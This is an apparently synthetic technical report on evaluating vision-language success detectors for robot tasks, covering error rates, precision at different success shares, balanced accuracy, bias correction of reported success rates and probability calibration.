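# Evaluating vision-language success detectors as binary classifiers of task completion

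## What a success detector decides and how a verdict can be wrong

A vision-language success detector is a machine-learning model that takes a written instruction and images of an attempt to carry it out, and returns a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. Most work on these detectors concerns robot arms that pick up, stack, insert or fold objects. One experiment with such an arm can produce thousands of recorded attempts, and watching them all to find out which succeeded takes a lot of labor. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench*, a comparison of thirteen detectors, that robotics groups increasingly use a model instead and treat its verdicts as the truth.

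A small tabletop arm is given the instruction "Insert the colourful ring into the central wooden peg". One camera films it from the front, another from above, and a third from the arm's wrist. After the arm stops, the detector described in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the front camera and the last frame from each of the other two. It returns an estimated probability of success, which was 0.995 for an attempt that ended with the ring on the peg. Chen treats anything above 0.5 as a verdict of "success". An attempt succeeds only if the task is complete by the end, so a dropped ring, a ring in the wrong place, an unfinished attempt and a neatly executed different task are all failures.

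The recordings come from *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a public collection by Praveen Selvaraj, Lorenzo Uttini and Ville Kuosmanen. Seven policies tried the ring task 30 times each. A policy is the robot's learned controller, which takes the current camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movement. A rollout is the recording of one attempt, whether a policy or a human operator drove the arm. An operator watched and scored each of the policies' attempts, and their success rates on this task ranged from 13% to 60%. The operator's score serves as the reference label, the outcome that a test of a detector takes as true. In other tests, a simulator or a fixed rule supplies this label.

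Several cameras help because one view can hide the outcome, but they don't guarantee a correct verdict. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a gripper whose jaws never closed on a bunch of grapes. In one camera view the grapes appear to be in the gripper, but the other two show them still on the table. The model under test had all three views and still returned "success".

### Three ways to build a detector

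An engineer may not need a vision-language model to detect success on a single task. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025), a robot hangs a roll of tape on a hook, and a script judges success by the colour of one hand-picked pixel above the hook. This check has close to zero error, but it is useless for any other task and stops working if the camera moves. With a general detector, the engineer describes the task in a sentence instead of writing a script for it.

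An early way of doing that relied on image-text similarity. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers (vectors) that point in similar directions when the sentence fits the image. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the current image *o* with the description *l* of the goal and with descriptions of other tasks, and converted the similarities into a probability:

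$$p = \frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}$$

Here *f* and *g* are CLIP's image and text encoders, the sum runs over the goal and its alternatives, and τ controls how sharply the probability favours the best match. The verdict is "success" when *p* exceeds a chosen threshold. *p* measures how well the goal's description fits the image compared with the alternatives, so a different list of alternatives gives a different *p* for the same image. Small objects are a further problem. In a simulated insertion task in *Reward-Zero* (2026), a peg about 2 cm in size covers roughly seven pixels of the 224-by-224 image that CLIP receives. The whole peg fits inside one of the patches CLIP divides the image into, and the similarity score barely changes with how far the peg is inserted.

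Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower data. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a language model that also accepts images, and introduced what became the field's standard question: "Did the robot/agent/person successfully {task}?" Human raters marked the frame at which each attempt succeeded, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers then cut the recordings into short clips and paired each clip with the question and the correct answer, "yes" if the clip ended in success and "no" otherwise. They used the same method for a simulated household, a real robot arm handling gears, and first-person videos of people. On the gear task, it worked better from a new camera angle than most of the purpose-built classifiers did. RoboJev continues this line of work with 52,598 training episodes.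 Chen compares the scores the model gives to the words "true" and "false" at the point where its answer would begin, instead of having it write out an answer.

The simplest option is to prompt a general-purpose model without training it further. *InSight* (2026), a system for teaching robots new skills, gives the model one picture from before the action and one from after. The prompt names the task, includes the question "Was the task completed?" and requires an answer of true or false with a one-sentence reason. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) uses a longer prompt with nine images. The first shows the scene with a red box around the target object, and the other eight show the attempt in order. The model must classify whether the gripper touched anything, whether it touched the right object, and whether it closed around it. The extra detail matters in a cluttered scene, where a robot can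 grasp the wrong object perfectly. A detector can also work without a written answer. *TOPReward* (2026) builds its success score partly from the probabilities that a general model, with no further training, assigns to "yes" and "no".

### Progress scores, confidence and monitors

A robot produces or attracts several other numbers that look like verdicts on success.

A progress score is different from a success verdict. *RoboReward-4B*, a model that grades robot videos, returns a whole number from 1 to 5, where 4 means that the final state is right in region and intent but misses one minor requirement. If the instruction is to put a ring on a peg, a ring left leaning against the top of the peg might well earn a 4, but the correct verdict is still "failure". Some models are designed to report the two separately. Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documentation describes one output for progress and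 another for the probability of success, both computed for every frame. Google also evaluates them separately. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports 57.4% accuracy at placing a frame in one of five bands of progress and lists success detection as a different benchmark.

A policy's confidence in its actions can be a poor guide to whether it completed the task. OpenVLA, a widely used policy, generates each movement as seven tokens, one per dimension of the movement, and assigns a probability to each. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average these probabilities into one confidence value. They acknowledge that training ties the probabilities to the next action and not to the outcome of the attempt, but argue that the two should often go together, since a policy in a familiar situation tends both to favour one action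 strongly and to succeed. However, a robot can miss its grasp while the policy still assigns high probabilities to closing and lifting the empty gripper. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested OpenVLA's confidence on 100 simulated starting configurations and measured an AUROC of 0.4485. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, and random scoring would be expected to give 0.5. Retraining the policy on the outcomes of its own attempts raised the AUROC to 0.7327 but lowered the policy's success rate from 58% to 55% of the configurations.

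Monitors read a policy's internal states while it is running. In *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, a small network takes the policy's internal activations at each step and outputs a failure score. When the score crosses a limit, the robot can stop or call for help. Such a monitor can warn of failure before the attempt ends, unlike a detector that waits for the final frame, but it depends on access to one particular policy. A success detector needs only the recording and the instruction, so it applies equally to a competitor's robot or an arm that a person is steering by hand.

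### What people do with a verdict

Navasardyan and colleagues list four uses for success detection, and a wrong verdict does different damage in each. The most immediate use is deciding whether to retry. Graesser and Xu (2026) write in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that success detection lets a robot choose between repeating a failed step and going on to the next. If the detector accepts a failure, the robot goes on with the ring still on the table, and if it rejects a success, the robot tries to insert a ring that is already in place.

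Verdicts are also used to estimate how good a policy is, by running it many times and counting the accepted attempts. *ArmnetBench v0.1* relied on people to score the rollouts, which took about ten seconds of active work each, including resetting the scene, and it aims to have a model take over part of the scoring. False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in the count, so this use tolerates errors better than the others, but the errors are also harder to notice.

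A third use is filtering training data. Many policies learn by imitation, copying the movements in recorded attempts, so failed attempts should be left out. *InSight* keeps only the trials that its detector accepts and uses them as new demonstrations. Du and colleagues filtered human demonstrations in the same way before training policies on them. Any failure that the detector wrongly accepts becomes an example for the policy to copy.

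The remaining use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error. The policy makes an attempt, a reward function assigns a number to what happened, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. A reward that is 1 when the task is judged done and 0 otherwise is called sparse, since a near miss gets the same reward as no attempt. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trains a robot arm on assembly jobs such as inserting computer memory, with a reward of 1 whenever the output of a learned success classifier exceeds 0.85. In experiments by Baumli and colleagues, the verdict "success" also ended the attempt, and the true outcome played no part in training. A policy trained this way gets better at whatever the detector accepts, which will usually be the task.

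### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict is either a false positive, which is a failure that the detector accepts as a success, or a false negative, which is a success that it rejects. As an invented example, suppose a detector judges 100 attempts at the ring task, of which 40 really succeeded.

| | Verdict "success" | Verdict "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on the peg | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
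| Ring not on the peg | 12 (false positives) | 48 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real successes that the detector accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, here 36 of 48, or 75%. If the detector were used to filter demonstrations, a quarter of those it accepted would show a robot failing, and using it to estimate the policy's success rate would give 48% instead of 40%.

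Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed from one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it falls when successes become rarer, even if the detector doesn't change.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 84% in this example. A worthless detector can score high accuracy if most of the test cases belong to one class. RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to analyse robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. The test behind the published figure contained 960 failures and 244 successes, so always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7%.

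Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by taking the mean of recall and specificity. The invented detector above gets 85%. RoboFAC-7B, with a recall of 2 in 30 and perfect specificity, gets 53%. A detector that always gives the same answer gets 50%, however many successes the set contains. Papers differ in which outcome they count as positive. This report uses success, but work on monitors usually uses failure, so a "false positive" in *SAFE* is an alarm during an attempt that succeeded.

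On this measure, fine-tuning is not clearly worthwhile. Chen ran RoboJev and the model it was fine-tuned from on identical images. On 268 rollouts from the type of arm that had supplied part of the training data, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 rollouts from laboratories and robots outside the robot-specific training data, the fine-tuned model scored 78.2% and the original 79.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five specialised detectors in their comparison scored below the general models they were built from, by 0.2 to 8.8 percentage points. The best of the thirteen models compared was a general one, Gemini 3 Flash, at 77%. Newer general models may also do worse on unfamiliar robots. In Chen's test, GPT-6 Astra, given only four frames per attempt, scored 93.3% on the familiar type of arm and 77.8% on the other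 robots.

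## Precision, recall and the share of successes

Precision, the fraction of accepted attempts that really succeeded, depends on the detector's false positive and false negative rates and on how often the policy succeeds. An engineer therefore cannot calculate it from a balanced accuracy of 95% alone.

Suppose a policy makes *N* attempts and a share *s* of them succeed. There are *sN* successes, of which the detector accepts recall · *sN*. There are (1 − *s*)*N* failures, of which it accepts FPR · (1 − *s*)*N*, where FPR stands for the false-positive rate. Precision is the number of accepted successes divided by the number of accepted attempts, and *N* cancels:

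$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\cdot s}{\text{recall}\cdot s + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for medical tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as the "positive predictive value", with disease prevalence in place of *s*.

Suppose a detector judges 10,000 attempts with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, which would be a good result by the standards of published tests.

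| Success share | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its precision falls as successes become rarer. When one attempt in twenty succeeds, about half of the attempts it accepts are failures, and when one in a hundred succeeds, 85% are. A policy that has only begun to learn a difficult task has a success rate close to that of the bottom row, so most of the rewards it collected would be for failed attempts.

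The formula is easier to use as odds. Before the verdict, the odds that an attempt succeeded are *s* to (1 − *s*). A verdict of "success" multiplies them by recall/FPR, which is 18 for this detector, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or a probability of 15%. Raising recall alone to 100% would increase the precision in the bottom row only from 15% to 17%. The false-positive rate matters far more. It would have to fall to about 0.1% for precision to reach 90% at a success share of 1%.

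Few published tests are large enough to confirm a false-positive rate that low. If a detector rejects all of 50 failed attempts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 failed attempts with no false acceptances.

### How uneven real collections are

The share of successes varies across almost the whole range from 0 to 100% in collections of robot recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues counted the labelled attempts available in each of their sources before sampling. RH20T, a large collection in which people steer the robots, had 11,633 successes and 838 failures. PhAIL, in which learned policies move items from one bin to another, had 31 successes and 493 failures. The table below shows the results of applying the hypothetical detector described above to six of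 these sources. The last column is the share of the detector's "failure" verdicts that would be correct.

| Collection | Successes | Failures | Success share | Precision | Correct "failure" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RH20T | 11,633 | 838 | 93% | 99.6% | 41% |
| REASSEMBLE | 4,035 | 516 | 89% | 99% | 55% |
| SimplerEnv | 1,669 | 1,041 | 62% | 97% | 86% |
| ArmnetBench (one policy) | 171 | 174 | 50% | 95% | 91% |
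| RoboFAC (real robot) | 244 | 960 | 20% | 82% | 97% |
| PhAIL | 31 | 493 | 6% | 53% | 99% |

The problem is reversed on RH20T, where nearly every accepted attempt is a real success. Most of the rejected attempts are successes too, because the dataset has so many successes that can be rejected by mistake. A group using the detector to find failures to study would spend more than half its time reviewing successful attempts.

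These shares depend on how each group collected its data and are weak evidence of how often robots succeed in general. RH20T and REASSEMBLE, an assembly dataset also recorded by people, contain mostly successes because human operators usually finish the task. RoboFAC's creators set out to collect failures, as did Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025). *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* presents their dataset, ViFailback, which has 657 successful and 4,545 failed attempts. People steered the arm in 4,995 of these 5,202 attempts.

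Navasardyan and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of successes and failures where they could, which makes a test more informative for a given amount of labelling. They couldn't do this on PhAIL because the part they drew from contained only 13 successes, which they tested alongside 67 failures. Changing the verdict on one success therefore moves balanced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for one failure. The gap in balanced accuracy on PhAIL between Gemini 3 Flash (0.89) and Gemma-4-31B (0.67) could be smaller than it looks.

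### Plain accuracy and the more common answer

RoboFAC-7B, which rejects nearly everything, had a balanced accuracy of 0.533 against a published plain accuracy of 0.806. To find out whether the two results conflict, Navasardyan and colleagues kept the rates they had measured for failures and successes and changed only the mix of attempts to that of the published test:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{960}{1204}\cdot\tfrac{30}{30} + \tfrac{244}{1204}\cdot\tfrac{2}{30} = 0.811$$

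That is within half a percentage point of the published figure, but barely above the 0.797 that a model would score by answering "failure" every time. Almost all of the model's apparent skill at detecting failure came from the high share of failures in the test.

The recalculation uses only 30 successes, of which the model accepted 2, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. But even 22% would raise the accuracy on the published mix only to 0.84, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact recall. In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) report 480 failures and 122 successes on the real robot, exactly half the counts that Navasardyan and colleagues use, so the proportion is the same. Ye and colleagues trained their model to explain and correct failures as well as detect them, and low recall on successes doesn't show that it is bad at those other tasks.

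ViFailback's test set is even more lopsided, with 445 failures and 55 successes, so answering "failure" every time would give an accuracy of 0.890. Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model from which Zeng and colleagues built their detector, scored 0.900, or 450 correct verdicts out of 500. Its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 55%, if it recognised all the failures but only 5 of the successes, to 94%, if it recognised all the successes and 395 of the failures. Navasardyan and colleagues had no ViFailback recordings in their comparison, so they could not narrow this range as they did for RoboFAC-7B.

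Plain accuracy distorts results little when successes and failures are about equally common. Guardian, another specialised detector, had published accuracies of 0.77 and 0.85 on two test sets with almost equal numbers of each. Navasardyan and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 0.74 and 0.85 on the same two sources.

### What F1 and balanced accuracy leave out

F1 is a common alternative to accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in terms of counts it is

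$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out two defects. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so correct rejections earn nothing directly. And the score changes with the choice of which outcome to count as positive. On the published RoboFAC mix, a detector that always answers "failure" has an F1 of 0.89 if failure is the positive outcome and 0 if success is. Since F1 contains precision, it also moves with the success share: the detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 scores 0.92 when half the attempts succeed and 0.26 when one in a hundred does.

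Balanced accuracy has neither defect. If the two error rates are stable, it is the same at every success share, so it is a sensible way to compare detectors across test sets. For the same reason, it does not show how a detector will perform at the success share where it will be used. The three invented detectors below all have a balanced accuracy of 92.5%.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at *s* = 50% | Precision at *s* = 5% | Precision at *s* = 1% |
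|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 87% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.86 | 0.01 | 99% | 82% | 46% |

The detectors are hard to distinguish on a balanced test, but for a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the detector in the last row has more than seven times the precision of the one in the first row.

In an early robotics paper, *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, Luo (2024) fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, to recognise whether a robot had put one cup into another. After training on 5 recordings, the model had a false-positive rate of 2%, a false-negative rate of 9% and a balanced accuracy of 94%. After training on 25, the figures were 7%, 0% and 97%. The second version has the higher balanced accuracy, but at a success share of 1% its precision would be 13%, against 31% for the first. The test had only 100 images,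 so the gap in false-positive rates reflects only a few images, and the "failures" were frames from earlier in completed demonstrations. Because Luo reports both error rates, a reader can work out the precision for any success share, which balanced accuracy alone doesn't allow.

Collot and colleagues nevertheless recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between detectors, and their reason is a good one for a particular purpose. They study language models that grade the answers of other models, and they want to compare how often those models do something. If the true rates of two models differ by Δ*s*, the reported rates differ by

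$$\Delta_{\text{reported}} = (\text{recall} - \text{FPR})\cdot\Delta s$$

A detector's verdicts reflect more of a real difference between models when its recall minus its false positive rate is larger. This quantity, Youden's J, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two measures always rank detectors in the same order. In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the grader that best ranked the models in 75% of scenarios, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1.

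One of Collot and colleagues' real examples shows where their advice stops applying. Two graders looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which contained one. Grader A had a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and grader B had 0.57 and 0.92. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and Collot and colleagues call it the better choice. But only 32% of the answers A flagged were real violations, compared with 41% for B. If the answers were robot attempts and the flagged ones became demonstrations, A would supply 63 good examples and 133 bad ones, and B would supply 47 good and 69 bad. A group that wants clean demonstrations could reasonably prefer B. It might also reject both, or raise the threshold, which lowers both the false-positive rate and recall.

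### A detector can overstate and understate success

When an engineer counts verdicts to estimate a policy's success rate, how far the false acceptances and false rejections cancel again depends on *s*.

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) evaluates robot policies in generated videos instead of on a physical robot. A video model takes the first camera image and a sequence of robot movements and generates a video of what would follow. GPT-5 then receives the instruction and 32 frames of the video and decides whether the task was completed. The policy's estimated success rate is the share of videos that GPT-5 judges successful.

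Wu and Gao compared GPT-5's verdicts with human labels on 100 real recordings, 50 of them successes and 50 failures. GPT-5 agreed with the label on 78. Its recall was 0.66 and its specificity was 0.90 (a false-positive rate of 0.10). Wu and Gao conclude that GPT-5 "under-reports success rather than inflating it".

That is correct for the 100 recordings, where the true rate was 50% and GPT-5 accepted 38%. It isn't correct for every policy. With these error rates, the expected reported rate is

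$$0.66\,s + 0.10\,(1-s) = 0.10 + 0.56\,s$$

With GPT-5 as the detector, a policy that never succeeds would get a reported success rate of 10%. One that succeeds 5% of the time would get 12.8%, more than double its true rate, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would get 54.8%. The reported and true rates are equal when 0.10 + 0.56*s* = *s*, so *s* = 0.10/0.44, or about 23%. GPT-5 overstates success rates below that point and understates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general crossing point, which is FPR/(FPR + 1 − recall) in the terms used here.

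The 23% crossing point is a rough estimate, because five false acceptances among 50 failures are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 3% to 22%. If the true recall is 0.66, the crossing point lies between 9% and 39%.

Wu and Gao also compared estimated with real success rates for seven policies and found an average gap of only 1.73 percentage points. If the generated videos were faithful and GPT-5 made errors on them at the rates measured on the real videos, a gap that small would occur only for policies that succeed between about 19% and 27% of the time. Either most of the policies were in that range, or errors in the generated videos cancelled out errors in GPT-5's verdicts. If the errors cancelled out, the agreement might not hold for another set of policies.

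A high correlation is even weaker evidence. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses GPT-5 in much the same way, on generated videos of six policies with 90 sessions each, and reports a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and real success rates. This is good evidence that the method ranks policies correctly, but correlation stays the same if every estimate is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. If a detector's estimate were 0.10 + 0.56*s* for every policy, where *s* is the policy's true success rate, the correlation would be 1, but the estimate for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would be about 60%.

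### Correcting the reported rate

If the error rates are known, an engineer can undo the distortion. The reported rate is recall · *s* + FPR · (1 − *s*), and solving for *s* gives

$$s = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. For the GPT-5 detector, the correction changes a reported success rate of 38% to 0.28/0.56, or 50%, and a reported rate of 15% to 9%.

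The correction turns a reported rate of 8% into −4%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible value means no true rate could be expected to produce the reported one with those error rates. This may be due to chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the error rates are wrong. The correction also fails when recall equals FPR, because the detector then accepts successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about *s*.

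Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the share of successes differs between the labelled test and the new attempts, provided that recall and FPR stay the same. Engineers can therefore measure the error rates on a balanced set and apply them to a policy that rarely succeeds. For a policy with a true success rate of 5%, the correction changes GPT-5's estimate from 12.8% to 5%. Adding 12 points to the estimate, because it was 12 points too low on the balanced recordings, would instead give 24.8%.

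#### Uncertainty in the error rates

The correction divides by recall minus FPR, so it magnifies every uncertainty in the inputs. Suppose the reported rate *p* comes from *n* attempts, the recall *R* from *m*₁ labelled successes, and the false-positive rate *F* from *m*₀ labelled failures. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate *ŝ*, which in this notation is

$$\frac{1}{(R-F)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{R(1-R)\,\hat{s}^2}{m_1}+\frac{F(1-F)(1-\hat{s})^2}{m_0}\right]$$

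If GPT-5 accepted 38% of 200 new attempts, the corrected rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval from roughly 32% to 68%. Running more attempts shrinks only the first term in the brackets, because the 100 labelled recordings fix the other two. Even with unlimited attempts, the interval would extend 14 points on each side. If people had instead labelled 100 of the policy's own attempts, without using the detector, the interval would have extended about 10 points on each side.

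A detector can be too inaccurate to be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues work out when correction works better than using the same labels directly on the new attempts. If recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the advantage is then greatest for true success rates near 50%. None of the seven language-model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for correction to be the better choice. For the hypothetical detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, correction would be better at a true success rate of 50% or 10%, but not at 5%.

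Low success rates are hard to estimate because false acceptances are then as numerous as successes, so a small error in the FPR has a large effect on the estimate. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a survey of pregnant women, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

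The remedy is to label more failures. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between successes and failures. For the hypothetical detector and a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the rule works out to about seven labelled failures for each labelled success. Failures are also easier to find, because such a policy produces many of them.

#### Error rates that change with the policy

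Adding more labels from attempts like those in the existing set does not help if the detector's error rates are different on the new attempts. Suppose the invented detector's false-positive rate is 0.05 on the labelled set but 0.10 on a new policy's failures, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time. The correction would lower the reported success rate from 14% to 10.6%, which is still about twice the true rate, and the error would not be detectable from the verdicts alone.

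*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in a simulated experiment. A robot arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judged the final image from a low front camera. In one common failure, the arm held the cube over or inside the tray without letting go. The model accepted 31.1% of these failures as successes when the policy was untrained and 50.0% after the policy had learned from its own successes. The images, prompt and threshold were of the same kind throughout, and the simulator, not the vision-language model, selected the attempts used for training. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, but a larger share of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap beneath it.

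The 31.1% and 50.0% apply to one type of failure. The policy made that failure much less often after training, so the number of wrongly accepted attempts still fell. But the acceptance rate measured on the untrained policy would have been the wrong one for correcting later results.

Comparing two policies is more error-prone than estimating the success rate of one, because error rates measured on policy A's attempts may not hold for policy B. For example, a detector might have a recall of 0.90 on both but accept 5% of A's failures and 15% of B's, perhaps because B tends to fail in ways the camera does not capture. If A truly succeeds 45% of the time and B 40%, the reported rates are 43% and 45%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 45% and 47%, so B still ranks higher despite being the worse policy.

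Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data from language models answering examination questions. For biology questions, one grader's recall minus FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, and a correction that used shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before sharing them, and treating every estimate with caution when recall minus FPR is small. For robots, measuring the rates separately requires a person to label some successes and some failures from each policy in the comparison, which reduces the labour the detector saves.

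## Calibration of the success probability

Reducing a detector's probability to "success" or "failure" discards information. RoboJev assigned one attempt at the ring task a probability of 0.995, but an attempt with a probability of 0.51 would also have been labeled a success. An engineer might accept the first attempt without review and send the second to a person, or average the probabilities over many attempts to estimate a policy's success rate. Both uses require probabilities that match how often attempts succeed.

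A detector is calibrated if, among all the attempts to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* really succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{stated probability}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

Of 100 attempts with a stated probability of 0.8, about 80 should be successes.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. A detector that gives 0.60 to every success and 0.55 to every failure has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because the attempts scored 0.60 always succeed and those scored 0.55 always fail. Conversely, a constant output equal to the success rate is perfectly calibrated, as Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. For example, a detector could output 0.4 for every attempt by a policy that succeeds 40% of the time, whatever the images show. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and it would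 be useless for judging any single attempt.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the attempts into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share that succeeded, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\right|$$

Here bin *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* attempts, with average stated probability *p̄*ₖ and observed success share *ȳ*ₖ. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

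$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The invented detector below judged 20 attempts and used only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Attempts | Successes | Observed share | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

In the first row, each success adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum of squared errors and each failure adds 0.01. The ECE is (10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.1)/20 = 0.075, and the Brier score is 3.75/20 = 0.1875.

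A reliability diagram plots the observed share of successes against the predicted probability, so a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. This detector has one point above the diagonal at 0.1, where its probability is too low, and one below it at 0.9, where its probability is too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents. The point at 0.9 represents only five attempts, and even if 0.9 were exactly right, four or fewer of the five would succeed 41% of the time. Because of this chance variation, even a perfectly calibrated detector will usually have an ECE above zero on a small test set.

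The Brier score is the sum of two parts, one for miscalibration and one for how poorly the probabilities separate successes from failures. In the example these are 0.0075 and 0.18. Replacing 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.9 with 0.8 would eliminate the first part and leave the second unchanged. Always answering 0.45, the overall success share, would give an ECE of zero, so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would prefer it to the original probabilities, even though it would raise the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.2475.

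Papers also define ECE in two ways, using either the success probability or the confidence in the chosen answer. Guo and colleagues, who studied classifiers with many classes, used the second, under which a success probability of 0.1 becomes 0.9 confidence in "failure". This can hide a consistent bias. Suppose a detector gives 0.1 to attempts of which 20% succeed, and 0.9 to an equal number that all succeed. Every probability is 0.1 too low. But all the answers have 0.9 confidence, and they are right 80% of the time for "failure" and 100% for "success", which averages to 90%, so the second definition gives an ECE of zero.

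### Where the probability comes from

A vision-language model generates text, so an engineer has to choose how to get a probability out of it. One way is to read the model's internal scores. Before producing each token, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. If *z*₁ is the logit of "true" and *z*₀ that of "false", the success probability is

$$p=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)}}$$

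Only the difference between the two logits matters.

*TOPReward*, from February 2026, tests how well such scores work without any training on robot data. It prompts the model with the video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, then takes the log-probability of "True" as the next token. For success detection, it combines how much the lead of "True" over "False" grows from the beginning to the end of the video with the lead of "Yes" over "No" when the model sees the whole video. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, this score had an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.930 for Robometer-4B, which has a trained success output.

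This is good evidence that an untrained model's token scores can rank attempts, but the combined score is not a probability. The method standardises each of the score's two parts by subtracting the test-set average and dividing by the standard deviation, so the same attempt would get a different score in a set with more failures.

The raw probability of "True" isn't calibrated either. For 150 successful attempts paired with their correct instructions, its average logarithm was −1.68, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.19. With instructions taken from other tasks, the average was −5.04, or a probability of about 0.006. The model distinguishes the two cases clearly, but its probability is much too low for true statements. One reason may be that the raw probability is spread over the whole vocabulary, whereas the two-token formula compares "True" only with "False".

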